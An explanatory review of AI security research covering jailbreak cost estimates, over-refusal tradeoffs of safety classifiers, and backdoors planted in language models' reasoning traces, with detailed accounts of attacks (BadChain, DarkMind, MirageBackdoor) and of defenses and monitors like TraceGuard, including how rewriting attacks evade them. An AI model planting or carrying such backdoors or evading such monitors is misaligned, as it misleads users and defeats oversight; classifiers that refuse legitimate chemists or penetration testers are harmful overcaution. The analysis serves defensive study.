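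*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, and Grok broke for $24 in its weakest area. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

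The price of finding a jailbreak is easier to use than a claim that a model is "robust", because a reader can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. It is still an estimate from a limited set of attacks, and one cheaper method would lower it. The price may also apply only to the first attacker, because if they publish the jailbreak, others can use it for free until the company blocks it.

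Getting past a defense can cost the attacker money and also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two jailbreaks that disguise requests and answers affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that a better jailbreak could preserve more of the model's ability.

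Sharma and colleagues estimated the value of partial protection with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps in a process. The chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present this as an illustration, which is appropriate because attackers can retry failed steps, and a universal jailbreak would make success at one step a good predictor of success at the next.

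### What the defense costs its users

Rando and colleagues point out that a model refusing every request is perfectly safe but useless, so a success rate means little without the false alarms and lost abilities that came with it. All of these figures should come from the same system with the same settings. For example, Anthropic's prototype had a 44% refusal rate, so its success rate should be reported with that figure and not with a refusal rate measured on a different system or under different settings.

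The comparison also needs a fair baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version refused 0.05% of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own build of the older design, and the drop from that figure is only about a third. The reduction in extra computation is much clearer, from 23.7% for the original system to about 1% for the final version.

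A low average refusal rate can hide frequent false alarms for some groups of users. Most people never ask about toxic chemicals or software exploits, so a filter can refuse many legitimate chemists and still have a tiny overall refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in false alarms on chemistry questions. For Fable 5, Anthropic expects to block penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a client's systems with permission, until it has a better way to recognize who is asking. Designers should report refusal rates separately for chemists, security professionals, and other groups whose ordinary work looks most like an attack.

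## How do backdoors in reasoning traces work, and how do the proposed defenses try to stop them?

A reasoning-trace backdoor makes a language model add or change steps in its written reasoning when a trigger is present, leading to a wrong answer. The other steps are often correct, so the reasoning still looks like an explanation for that answer.

Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, give an example from a model with a planted backdoor. A farmer's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question asks how much she earns. With the trigger in the question, the model's reasoning went as follows:

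1. She has 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs to sell.
2. She earns 9 × 2 = 18 dollars.
3. The result becomes 18 × 2.1 = 37.8.
4. The answer is 37.8.

The correct answer is 18. Every calculation is right and the final answer agrees with the trace, but nothing in the question calls for step 3. A program that only rechecks the arithmetic would miss this error, which a careful reader would notice.

### Where the attacker plants the extra step

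One way in is through the prompt. In chain-of-thought prompting, a prompt contains a few worked examples for the model to imitate. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BadChain*, poison some of these examples. A clean example consists of a question q, reasoning steps x₁ to x_M and an answer a. The poisoned version is

(q + t, x₁, …, x_M, x\*, a\*),

where t is the trigger, x\* the extra step and a\* the wrong answer it leads to. The other examples stay clean, and the model picks up the rule that the extra step goes with the trigger. The attacker needs control of the prompt, as a dishonest prompt-writing service would have, but no access to the model's weights or training data.

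Across six sets of reasoning problems, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 76.6% on Llama 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on PaLM 2 and 97.0% on GPT-4. Two versions of an earlier prompt attack, which worked on simpler tasks, never exceeded 18.3%. Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra step, which gives the model a path from the question to the wrong answer. They also conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable. Four models are too few to establish this, but it is plausible because a model must be good at learning from examples to pick up the planted rule.

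Other attackers train the backdoor into the model's weights. ShadowCoT fine-tunes a model on questions that contain a trigger, each paired with corrupted reasoning and a matching wrong answer. BALD uses a similar method on models that control machines, for instance to make a driving system accelerate toward the car in front. Truong and Le adapted BALD to insert a false reasoning step instead. The victim can write a clean prompt and still get the planted step.

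In these attacks, the trigger is in the text the user submits. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes DarkMind, an attack that puts the trigger in the model's own reasoning instead. A dishonest developer hides conditional instructions in the standing prompt of a customized chatbot. The chatbot behaves normally until a certain phrase comes up in its reasoning trace, then follows the hidden instructions. Because the trigger appears in the trace, a filter that inspects the user's question can't detect it.

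### When the answer ignores the poisoned reasoning

Corrupting a reasoning trace does an attacker little good if the model's answer doesn't follow from it. Foerster and colleagues tested whether it does with an attack that changed only the reasoning. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples and up to 210 poisoned ones. Each poisoned trace started on one math problem, declared it equivalent to a different problem, and solved that one instead. The question and the final answer stayed correct. The problem itself activated the backdoor, without a separate trigger word.

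With all 210 poisoned examples, 63.75% of the traces on test questions ended on the wrong problem, but only 14% of the final answers did. Foerster and colleagues counted only 17 traces out of 680 that openly debated the false equivalence, and not all of them reached the right conclusion. Much more often, the answer section returned to the original problem without acknowledging the wrong reasoning.

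The researchers suspect that the model had learned to switch back to normal behavior at the special token separating the reasoning from the answer. To test this, they trained on examples with their own marker at the start of both the poisoned reasoning and the answer. The share of poisoned answers rose to 19.25%.

They describe the result as an emergent form of robustness to backdoors. That seems right for attacks that poison only the trace, but the training explains a good deal of it. Every poisoned example paired bad reasoning with a correct answer, which teaches a model to disregard the bad reasoning. In another run, they paired the bad reasoning for one of the three false equivalences with a matching wrong answer. On questions about that equivalence, 84% of the final answers were poisoned, while the rate for the other two stayed at about 14%. A model can therefore write out one line of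 reasoning and base its answer on another, and fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken the connection between the written reasoning and the answer.

Results from other attacks fit this account. When Truong and Le ran the BadChain attack on three open models, the planted step appeared in 82% to 87% of traces and the intended wrong answer in 79% to 83% of cases, so the wrong answer nearly always followed the planted step. Their fine-tuned backdoor in LLaMA-2 inserted the false step 83.8% of the time, but the final answer matched the attacker's target only 15.1% of the time and was correct only 5.1% of the time. Most answers were wrong but didn't match the target. An ASR for one of these backdoors means little unless the paper specifies whether it counts steps or answers.

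Foerster and colleagues also tried to remove the poisoned examples before training by using DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to flag logical inconsistencies. It flagged 63.8% of the poisoned examples in one set of problems, but also 43.9% of the clean ones, because clean reasoning often contains false starts and detours.

### Correct reasoning, then a wrong answer

*MirageBackdoor* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) exploits the gap between trace and answer with a backdoored model that reasons correctly but still gives the attacker's answer. The attacker trains the model on examples that pair a trigger and a correct trace with a wrong answer, then publishes it as a free download. Each training example also continues past the end of the visible output with an assessment of whether the attack worked. The finished model stops before the assessment, so users never see it.

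With 5% poisoned data, the attack success rate averaged over four sets of problems ranged from 83.7% to 95.8% across five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The same two-stage training without the hidden assessment gave rates of 45.2% to 71.5%. Further training on clean data lowered one model's rate from 95.8% to 92.1%.

Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge whether the traces were sound. For their smallest model, GPT-5 accepted 91% of the traces written with the trigger present, compared with 60% for DecepChain, an attack that corrupts the reasoning. A monitor that looks only for bad steps would miss most of these attacks.

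In principle, comparing the trace with the answer should expose these attacks. GPT-5 caught 80% of them this way on commonsense questions, 62% and 46% on two sets of math problems, and 6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The paper's text describes the check as effective on structured mathematics and weaker elsewhere, which is nearly the opposite of its figures. A mismatch between a trace that ends in 18 and an answer that gives a different number should be the easiest kind to spot, so the 6% needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

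*Unreal Thinking*, by Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), puts the backdoor in an adapter, a small file of extra weights that people download and attach to an open model. The attacker wants the model to produce harmful output rather than wrong sums. The first stage of training pairs the harmful output with harmless or refusing reasoning, so that the model learns to produce the output reliably. The second stage replaces that reasoning with text that fits the output. Chang and colleagues use two stages because teaching a model the output and the matching reasoning together tends to be unstable.

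### Scrambling the steps, or looking for a contradiction

The simplest defenses need no training. Xiang and colleagues proposed two themselves. Shuffle puts the reasoning steps in random order, and Shuffle++ also scrambles the individual words. Both are based on the assumption that the backdoor depends on an orderly path from the trigger to the wrong answer. But correct reasoning also depends on order, so shuffling disrupts it too. Xiang and colleagues judged both defenses ineffective overall.

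*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (2024) assumes that a backdoor is a shortcut from the trigger to a fixed output, produced by overfitting. If so, step-by-step reasoning should conflict with the planted answer. The defense therefore prompts the model for detailed reasoning and checks whether it conflicts with the answer. Foerster and colleagues put the detection rate at about 80% to 90% and note that two additional model calls per question triple the cost.

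The extra multiplication in the egg problem defeats this test because the trace and the answer agree. Truong and Le show an exchange in which GPT-OSS-20B correctly works out that a child has 9 toys, multiplies by 5 because of the trigger, and answers 45. When asked to look for contradictions, the model said there were none and added that the extra rule was arbitrary but consistently applied. It had identified the fault, but the defense checks only for contradictions.

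Truong and Le compared several defenses on GPT-OSS-20B, and the table gives their results for GSM8K. They don't say which attack they used, though the figures match their results for BadChain. Clean fine-tuning means further training on unpoisoned examples, and ONION is the filter that deletes out-of-place words.

| Defense | Traces that still contain the planted step | Accuracy on clean questions |
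|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 93.9% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| ONION | 64.8% | 87.9% |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Shuffle | 32.6% | 68.7% |
| Shuffle++ | 2.2% | 31.6% |
| Critical-CoT | 0.4% | 91.7% |

Shuffle++ nearly stops BadChain, but the model then gets two out of three ordinary questions wrong. Fine-tuning the model on clean data can't help, because BadChain poisons only the prompt.

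### Teaching the model to recognize a trigger

Other defenses retrain the model to protect itself. *Thought Purity* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning, which doesn't require hand-written examples of reasoning for the model to copy. During training, the model began to reject or warn about harmful content and to recover the correct answer. The method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on several kinds of question. Truong and Le describe it as a defense against poisoned prompts that doesn't carry over to backdoors in the weights, but they left it out of their comparison.

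Their own defense, Critical-CoT, is meant for both. It assumes that a trigger is an abnormal phrase with no bearing on the problem, so a model that learns to point out such phrases can safely ignore them. The training works as follows:

1. Take an ordinary question and insert one of about 50 constructed triggers, which include odd characters, rare phrases and everyday remarks. For prompt attacks, also add a worked example that contains a false step.
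2. Give this to a clean model along with a warning. It names the suspicious phrase or step, states that it will ignore it, and solves the problem properly.
3. Fine-tune the model to be protected on these responses, without the warning, and on an equal number of clean examples.
4. Train it further on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected.

The last step uses direct preference optimization. If y⁺ is the preferred response to a prompt x and y⁻ the rejected one, training minimizes

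−log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ),

where π is the probability that the model gives a response, π₀ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. For a question with a trigger, the rejected response follows the backdoor. For a clean question, it is a false alarm.

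The defense works best with both fine-tuning and preference training. On GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuning alone detected 92.6% of the false steps but raised false alarms on 13.4% of clean questions. Preference training alone almost never raised a false alarm, but detected only 24.3% of the false steps. Together they detected 98.9%, with 1.0% false alarms. About 1,000 training examples were enough. Across three models and three sets of questions, fewer than 1% of traces still contained the planted step, whether the backdoor was in the prompt or in the weights.

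It is harder to say how much of this was new to the model, because Truong and Le describe their two main test triggers as unseen but also list them as examples when they explain the training set. A test that changed the task gives better evidence. Models trained on arithmetic, where the false step multiplies the result, found 93% to 97% of the false steps in multiple-choice questions, where the false step moves the answer along by one letter. Models trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on arithmetic found 90% to 96%.

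Those attacks still used an explicit trigger. Truong and Le acknowledge that they didn't study semantic triggers, such as a topic or an intention. DarkMind's trigger, which appears in the model's own trace, and the math problems that acted as their own triggers would both challenge the assumption behind Critical-CoT, because the question contains no stray phrase for the model to set aside.

### TraceGuard checks each step

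TraceGuard makes no attempt to find the trigger. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, which first appeared in March 2026 and has since been revised, leave the suspect model unchanged and pass its finished trace to a separate, smaller model. This trace verifier labels every step as supported or unsupported. A step is supported if it follows from the question and the steps before it:

{x, z₁, …, z_{t−1}} ⊨ z_t,

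where x is the question and z_t the step under review. The first unsupported step is the "point of fracture", and any later step that depends on it counts as unsupported too. After the labels comes an overall verdict, benign or backdoored.

In one word problem, Lizette has 813 stamps, 125 more than Minerva. A corrupted trace correctly writes 813 = M + 125, where M is Minerva's count, but its third step concludes that M = 813 + 125, adding 125 instead of subtracting it. The fourth step adds correctly to get 938 but relies on the third, so the verifier should reject both.

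Guo and colleagues sort attacks by what goes wrong in the reasoning. In fallacy corruption, the attacker introduces a rule or operation that the task doesn't support, such as BadChain's multiplication. In latent manipulation, a hidden condition switches the model to a different way of reasoning. For example, a legal assistant might invent precedents only when a certain company and jurisdiction appear together. In post-hoc rationalization, the model produces a justification for an answer it has already chosen, or draws a conclusion that its own valid steps don't support. Their example is a compliance system that rejects an applicant over a protected characteristic and then falsely cites a missing qualification. They cite MirageBackdoor, among other work, for this family, but don't report a separate result for it.

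Real attacks tend to occur at predictable points in a trace, so a verifier could learn to guess from position alone. To prevent this, the data pipeline selected traces with fractures spread across early, middle and late steps. Two strong models checked the labels, and the researchers kept only traces on which both agreed, then reviewed a sample by hand.

Training has two stages. In the first, the verifier learns from 4,000 labeled traces by minimizing

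−Σ_t log P(v_t | x, z₁, …, z_t, v₁, …, v_{t−1}),

where v_t is the correct label for step t. This taught the format but also some bad habits. In the stamp problem, the verifier accepted the false third step. Analysis of its inputs suggested that reassuring wording ("using Lizette's known total as the reference base") had outweighed the plus sign. It then accepted the fourth step because the addition was correct.

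The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verifier writes several audits of the same trace, and training favors those that score above the group's average. Each audit earns

R = r_format + r_verdict + 2 r_step + r_consistency.

The format part checks that the audit has a label for every step and a verdict. The verdict part penalizes a missed backdoor more than a false alarm. The consistency part pays only if a verdict of "backdoored" comes with at least one unsupported step, and a verdict of "benign" with none. The step part, which has double weight, is

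r_step = α |P ∩ G| − β |G \ P| − γ |P \ G|,

where P is the set of steps that the verifier marked as unsupported and G is the correct set. It rewards hits and deducts for misses and false accusations, so an audit that reaches the right verdict by blaming the wrong step loses points. To keep the verifier from forgetting the first stage, training mixes in some of the original labeled traces.

The second stage reduced how often the verifier wrongly flagged clean traces, from 9.1% to 7.0% for the version built on Qwen3-4B and from 22.3% to 14.1% for one built on Llama-3.2-3B.

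### What the strict score measures

Guo and colleagues report a strict detection score from 0 to 100. A verdict counts as correct only if the label on every step is also correct. A verifier that labeled each step correctly 97% of the time, independently, would get every label right on a seven-step trace only 81% of the time (0.97⁷). The score averages F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, over backdoored and benign traces.

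The table shows results on 4,100 test traces. "Guard" marks the models trained as TraceGuard verifiers. The Chain-of-Scrutiny rows use a version that Guo and colleagues adapted to label individual steps, which the original doesn't do.

| Verifier | Latent | Fallacy | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no extra training | 32.2 | 42.2 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 50.7 | 69.1 | 60.8 |
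| Qwen3-4B with adapted Chain-of-Scrutiny | 61.6 | 66.1 | 71.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with adapted Chain-of-Scrutiny | 76.4 | 79.8 | 81.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Guard | 78.3 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Guard | 91.0 | 94.4 | 95.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B-Guard | 96.2 | 96.8 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra with instructions | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.6 |

The training clearly helps. Guo and colleagues emphasize that Qwen3-4B-Guard beats an untrained model five times its size, but this is less impressive than it sounds because Qwen3-4B already beat that model before the training, and better prompts alone roughly doubled the larger model's scores.

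GPT-5.6-Terra, a commercial model, did even better with only instructions. Guo and colleagues used it to write traces in another experiment, so if it also wrote some of the test traces, its near-perfect score may partly reflect familiarity with its own writing. The main reasons to use the small verifier are privacy and speed. It runs on a single local processor, so private traces stay on site. It produces its first word in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 622 for the commercial service, though a full audit takes longer.

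False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than you would expect from the scores. Suppose a company checks 10,000 traces, 10 of which contain a backdoor. At a false-alarm rate of 7%, about 700 clean traces would be flagged along with those 10. Some of the 700 would probably contain accidental mistakes, because an accidental error with a plus sign looks exactly like a planted one. Catching both is useful to someone who only wants correct answers, but a verdict of "backdoored" means only that a step doesn't follow, and isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the model.

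### Attacks left out of training

In the main results, TraceGuard had trained on all three attack families, and the same pipeline generated the training and test traces. The test therefore measures performance on new examples of known kinds of attack. Some examples are also rather blatant. In one post-hoc trace, the model writes in the first step that it will conclude with a particular answer and then justify it. The verifier labels that step as supported and flags a problem only at step 4, where the model assumes that people usually scan their paper files.

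In a harder test, Guo and colleagues trained new verifiers only on latent attacks and clean traces. The Qwen3-4B verifier scored 93.1 on fallacy attacks and 93.9 on post-hoc attacks, about 1 point below the version trained on all three attack families. The other three verifiers lost roughly 3 to 9 points.

This is good evidence that the verifier isn't just memorizing the marks of one attack family, a common failure among detectors for images and prompts. But the test is easier than a truly new attack would be, because all three families come from one pipeline and by definition share the feature the verifier checks for, a step that doesn't follow. Leaving out a whole type of question hurt the same small model far more than leaving out a family of attacks.

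TraceGuard also needs a written trace, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it can't check computation that the trace omits or misrepresents. Some newer models do part of their reasoning as internal numbers instead of words, and *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) already studies backdoors in such models.

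## Have reasoning-trace defenses been tested against attackers who adapt to them?

Reasoning-trace defenses have mostly not been tested against attackers who adapt to them. The table compares four defenses that rely on extra training, and only TraceGuard's main results include an attacker that responds to the defense. TraceGuard is the separate model that checks each step of a finished trace, and the attacker learned only whether it had accepted or rejected each trace.

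The last column covers a repair that Chang and colleagues tried on models they had backdoored themselves. They trained the models further on traces that combine ordinary reasoning with a safety check.

| | TraceGuard | Critical-CoT | Thought Purity | Chang and colleagues' repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge of the defense | Verdicts only; gradients in a side test | None | None in the main results | None in the main results |
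| Attacks seen in training | Three families of corrupted reasoning | About 50 triggers of three kinds | BadChain-style triggers | None |
| Held-out attacks | Two of the three families | New types of question, but no new kind of trigger | None in the main results | The designers' own backdoor |
| Adaptive or iterative test | Repeated rewriting; a gradient attack | None | Static attack in the main results | Static attack in the main results |
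| Budget | 20 queries per run, five runs per trace | One fixed attack | One fixed attack | One fixed attack |
| False alarms | 7.0% to 14.1% of clean traces | 0.8% to 1.2% of clean questions | Clean accuracy changed by −1.7 to +5.3 points | Refused 22% to 34% of safe prompts |

Older defenses fail even without an adaptive attack. On all three question sets that Truong and Le used, Chain-of-Scrutiny left the planted step in most traces, and Shuffle++ made the model answer most ordinary questions wrong.

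### Results against fixed attacks

*Thought Purity* trains a model to mark suspicious input and enclose the bad reasoning in tags. The training data imitate BadChain, an attack that plants its backdoor in the prompt, and the test uses BadChain's default trigger. This setup strongly favors the defense, yet the defense made little difference. Across two reasoning models and four sets of questions, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations and rose by 4 points in the other. ASR remained between 25% and 88%.

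The paper calls the reduction significant, which seems inconsistent with those figures. The safety rewards do seem to help, because training that rewarded only correct answers raised the ASR in six of the eight combinations. The defense also did better on Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary chat model, where the ASR on one set of questions fell from 68% to 23%. But when an unmodified attack still works this often, testing an adaptive one would add little information.

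The repair by Chang and colleagues did much better on its own test. With the trigger present, the ASR on a standard set of harmful requests fell from at least 99% to at most 1% on all three models. The repair never uses the trigger, so its success can't come from memorizing the trigger. However, the test used only the original backdoor and trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu had found that repaired image classifiers often responded to a slightly adjusted trigger, so it would be useful to test this repair against adjusted triggers too.

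The repair also made the models refuse more safe prompts, up from 14% to 16% before it to between 22% and 34% afterward. Two of the models complied with more unsafe prompts, up from 3% and 4% to 10%. Chang and colleagues fairly present the repair as a secondary analysis.

*STAR* (2026) proposes a detector for backdoors planted in prompts and tests it on five datasets and four models, with a delay of less than half a second. Testing on several datasets and models makes it less likely that the detector depends on any one of them, but it doesn't show how well the detector works against an attacker who designs prompts to evade it.

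### Critical-CoT and new kinds of trigger

Critical-CoT teaches a model to point out a trigger and ignore it. Truong and Le trained the model on odd characters, rare phrases and everyday remarks, then tested one trigger of each kind. The planted reasoning step remained in less than 0.5% of traces for each trigger. But all three kinds were in the training set, so the test doesn't show whether the model would recognize a kind it wasn't trained on.

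A better test would leave one kind of trigger, such as everyday remarks, out of training and use it only for testing. Truong and Le don't report such a test. They do say that 10 to 20 training triggers worked about as well as 50, which suggests that the model learns more than a list of phrases. The defense's success on a different type of question also suggests this. But all the triggers are irrelevant to the question, and an attacker who knows the defense would have an obvious reason to avoid irrelevant triggers.

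Their results on backdoors in the weights raise another doubt. On grade-school math problems, the defended LLaMA-2 model named the trigger in 79.0% of cases, but the planted step survived in only 0.32%. So in about a fifth of cases, the model avoided the planted step without naming the trigger. The extra training may have overwritten the backdoor.

To find out, Truong and Le could give the same backdoored model an equal amount of ordinary training. They tested clean fine-tuning as a rival defense, but apparently only against backdoors in the prompt, which fine-tuning can't remove. The type of backdoor matters because some survive further training better than others. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo and colleagues (not the designers of TraceGuard) found this for backdoors planted through reinforcement learning.

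The low false-alarm rate also comes from benchmark questions, which contain few stray remarks. Truong and Le argue that wrongly ignoring a remark does no harm, because the remark doesn't affect the answer. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but a passing remark may be important in a legal question or a request for advice. A prompt-only version of Critical-CoT once treated a harmless mention of Christmas as a trigger.

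### TraceGuard against repeated rewriting

In *TraceGuard*, Guo and colleagues used TAP, an existing attack program in which a language model proposes changes and builds on the promising ones. The attacking model was Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. The test worked as follows:

1. For each of two model families, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, select 180 corrupted traces that both the untrained model and its TraceGuard version had labeled perfectly, step by step.
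2. Let the attacker reword a trace and submit it to the verifier.
3. Tell the attacker only whether the verdict was "benign" or "backdoored".
4. Repeat for up to 20 queries. The attack succeeds if the verifier accepts a version that still contains the corrupted reasoning.
5. Run the whole attack five times on each trace.

That gives 900 runs for each of the four verifiers, or 3,600 in total. The attacker evaded the trained Qwen verifier in 26.7% of runs and the untrained one in 80.0%. For Llama, the rates were 37.9% trained and 88.0% untrained.

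The training clearly helped, though Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't eliminate the risk. An evasion rate of 27% to 38% is still high for a security filter, especially when the attacker is a mid-sized open model with 20 tries. The same verifiers scored 78 to 95 out of 100 on fixed traces, which might lead a reader to expect far less evasion.

Guo and colleagues call this attack adaptive because it responds to verdicts. It is iterative but not clearly adaptive under Athalye and colleagues' definition, because TAP is a general program that wasn't designed to attack TraceGuard, and Guo and colleagues don't report giving the attacking model a description of the defense.

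The attacker also had to keep the original question, the same wrong answer, the same type of corruption, and the number and order of the steps. These rules make the results easier to compare, but a real attacker could ignore most of them. In another way, the test was easier for the attacker than a real backdoor attack, because the attacker could edit the trace directly instead of having to get a model to write a suitable one by itself.

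### What the selection of traces does to the result

Every selected trace was one that the trained verifier already caught, so the evasion rate leaves out the traces it would have missed anyway. If m is the share missed with no rewriting and e is the evasion rate on the rest, the total share missed is

m + (1 − m)e.

The trained Qwen verifier detected 95.7% of post-hoc attacks, in which a model justifies an answer it has already chosen. With a miss rate of m = 4.3% and e = 26.7%, the total is about 30%. This estimate assumes the selected traces were typical, which is doubtful.

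The selection probably matters more for Llama, because the untrained Llama model scored less than 3 out of 100 at finding unsupported steps on the main benchmark. The traces it labeled perfectly must have been unusually easy for it, or it guessed the labels by luck. Easy traces would make the trained verifier look better than it is. If the untrained model was guessing, any rewording might change its answer, which would make it look worse.

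A control in which the attacker makes 20 rewrites without seeing any verdicts would show how much of its success comes from feedback rather than luck. Jain and colleagues ran a similar control in their contests between language models, and only the attackers that could see earlier attempts won.

### Twenty queries and five runs

Guo and colleagues plotted success against the number of queries. For the trained Llama verifier, the evasion rate reached 37.9% by the eighth query and didn't rise again. About 559 of the 900 runs had not succeeded by then, and up to 6,700 further queries produced no successes.

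The remaining traces may have been very hard to disguise. But the search may also have started repeating itself, since a program that finds hundreds of successes in eight rounds and none in the next twelve has probably stopped generating new kinds of attempts. Comparing the five runs on each trace would help distinguish these explanations. If the same traces survived every run, the verifier was strong on those traces. If different traces survived each run, success depended on how the search happened to start, and more runs would break more traces.

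The published average can't settle this. For the trained Qwen verifier, 26.7% of 900 runs is 240 successes. These could all come from 48 traces that the attacker broke every time, or they could include at least one success on each of the 180. The share of traces broken at least once therefore lies anywhere from 26.7% to 100%. If every run had the same independent chance, it would be

1 − (1 − 0.267)⁵ ≈ 79%.

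An attacker who needs one accepted trace and can restart the search would care about this number more than the average.

### Why the white-box figure is so low

Guo and colleagues also tested the verifier against an attacker who could read its gradients. They used GCG, the gradient attack on language models, to add a short text to the end of each trace. They treat this attacker as outside their main threat model.

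| Verifiers | Rewriting, verdicts only | Added text, with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80.0% and 88.0% | 34.4% to 47.8% |
| Trained | 26.7% and 37.9% | 1.1% with 16 tokens, 2.2% with 32 |

Full access should never lower an attacker's success rate, but here it did, even against the untrained verifiers. Training can't explain that result, so the likely cause is a weak attack.

The two attacks aren't quite comparable, though, because rewriting can change the wording of every step, while the gradient attack leaves the steps alone and adds at most 32 tokens. Each can produce traces that the other can't, so the result doesn't prove that the gradients were misleading, as a similar result on an image classifier might. Still, 1.1% and 2.2% are not estimates of how TraceGuard performs against an attacker with full access, who could also use the rewriting attack and so succeed at least 26.7%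 to 37.9% of the time.

The gradient attack worked on more than a third of traces with the untrained verifiers, so it wasn't completely broken, and this is reasonable evidence that training made the verifiers harder to fool with added text. But the sample is small. Guo and colleagues ran 720 attacks across four verifiers and two text lengths, or 90 per group if they divided them evenly. A rate of 1.1% is then one success, and 2.2% is two. For two successes in 90 attacks, the 95% interval is about 0.3% to 7.8%.

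The longer text also came with more optimization steps, and successes rose from one to two. Those counts are too small to tell whether the success rate had stopped rising. Guo and colleagues don't report the number of optimization steps or the exact loss. The loss matters because the verifier labels every reasoning step before it gives a verdict, so an attack aimed only at the verdict may be working against the labels that come first.

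### What carries over to new attacks

The best evidence that TraceGuard has learned something general is its performance on attacks left out of training. Verifiers trained only on latent attacks, in which a hidden condition changes how the model reasons, still did well on the other two families. They scored about 2 to 9 points lower on latent attacks than verifiers trained on all three families, and about 1 to 9 points lower on the other two. Since the drop was no larger on the unfamiliar attacks, much of it may have another cause, such as less varied training data.

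Guo and colleagues also switched off the weights that training had added to the verifiers, one band of layers at a time. The verifier trained on one family and the one trained on all three lost accuracy in nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.96. In both, the second of the five bands mattered most. This fits the idea that they use a shared test for unsupported steps, though it doesn't show that the test is hard to fool.

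The results were very different when Guo and colleagues changed the type of question, training each verifier only on commonsense questions and testing it on arithmetic and symbolic ones. The table gives the strict score, with the change from full training in parentheses.

| Verifier | Commonsense | Arithmetic | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.6 (+0.6) | 75.6 (−13.7) | 73.3 (−18.4) |
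| Qwen3-4B | 97.5 (+0.2) | 89.5 (−7.4) | 48.5 (−48.4) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.3 (+1.8) | 73.8 (−19.0) | 70.5 (−22.0) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.4 (−29.5) | 69.7 (−27.1) | 85.2 (−11.5) |

The Qwen verifier had transferred best across attack families but lost half its score on symbolic questions. Only 8.7% of its verdicts on clean symbolic traces were false alarms, so most of the loss seems to come from steps it misjudged in corrupted traces. The Llama verifier raised false alarms on 39.8% of clean symbolic traces. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse even on the commonsense questions it had trained on, so unfamiliar questions can't fully explain its drop.

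Part of what a verifier learns also depends on which model wrote its training traces. A Qwen verifier trained on 2,000 traces from GPT-5.6-Terra scored 82.5 on new traces from the same model, but 74.5 on traces from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 72.4 on traces from Qwen-Plus. Training on a more varied set, with 1,000 traces each from GPT and DeepSeek, raised the Qwen-Plus score to 76.4, which is still below 82.5.

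These results are compatible. The verifier has learned to look for steps that don't follow, which helps against several families of attack. It is much less reliable when the subject or the writing changes, and a real attacker may control both. Guo and colleagues motivate TraceGuard with code review, legal analysis and financial compliance, but test it on commonsense, arithmetic and symbolic questions. Its scores drop between commonsense and symbolic questions, so we can't assume they carry over to those applications.

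### An attacker who plants the backdoor with the verifier in hand

Someone who publishes a backdoored model can first obtain the defense and train the model to evade it. This attacker fits TraceGuard's threat model, which treats the model under inspection as completely untrusted. The published tests don't include a model trained to get past the verifier. Guo and colleagues generated the corrupted traces with their own pipeline, and the rewriting attack then edited those traces one at a time.

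Under the threat model, the attacker may not inspect the verifier. That would be hard to enforce, because Guo and colleagues released their training data, labels and training code. An attacker could train a close copy and practice on it without limit, never querying the real verifier. The restriction also conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key.

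Planting a backdoor is in some ways harder than rewriting one trace, because the model has to produce acceptable traces for questions the attacker has never seen, with only one chance at each. But the attacker does the work only once, and every copy of the model then carries the backdoor. Tan and Shokri planted comparable backdoors in image classifiers, and the backdoors survived filtering almost intact.

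TraceGuard might not fail as badly. In a math problem, a trace that leads to a wrong answer must contain an error, so a perfect verifier would catch it however the attacker worded it. Real verifiers make mistakes, and the rewriting test shows that an attacker can find many of them. How consistently a trained model could exploit those mistakes is unknown.

An adaptive attacker against Critical-CoT would plant a backdoor knowing that the defender will later run this particular training. The backdoor would have to still respond to its trigger afterward. An attacker who puts the backdoor in the prompt could instead write the prompt after studying the trained model. Truong and Le did not test either attack.

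### An evaluation protocol

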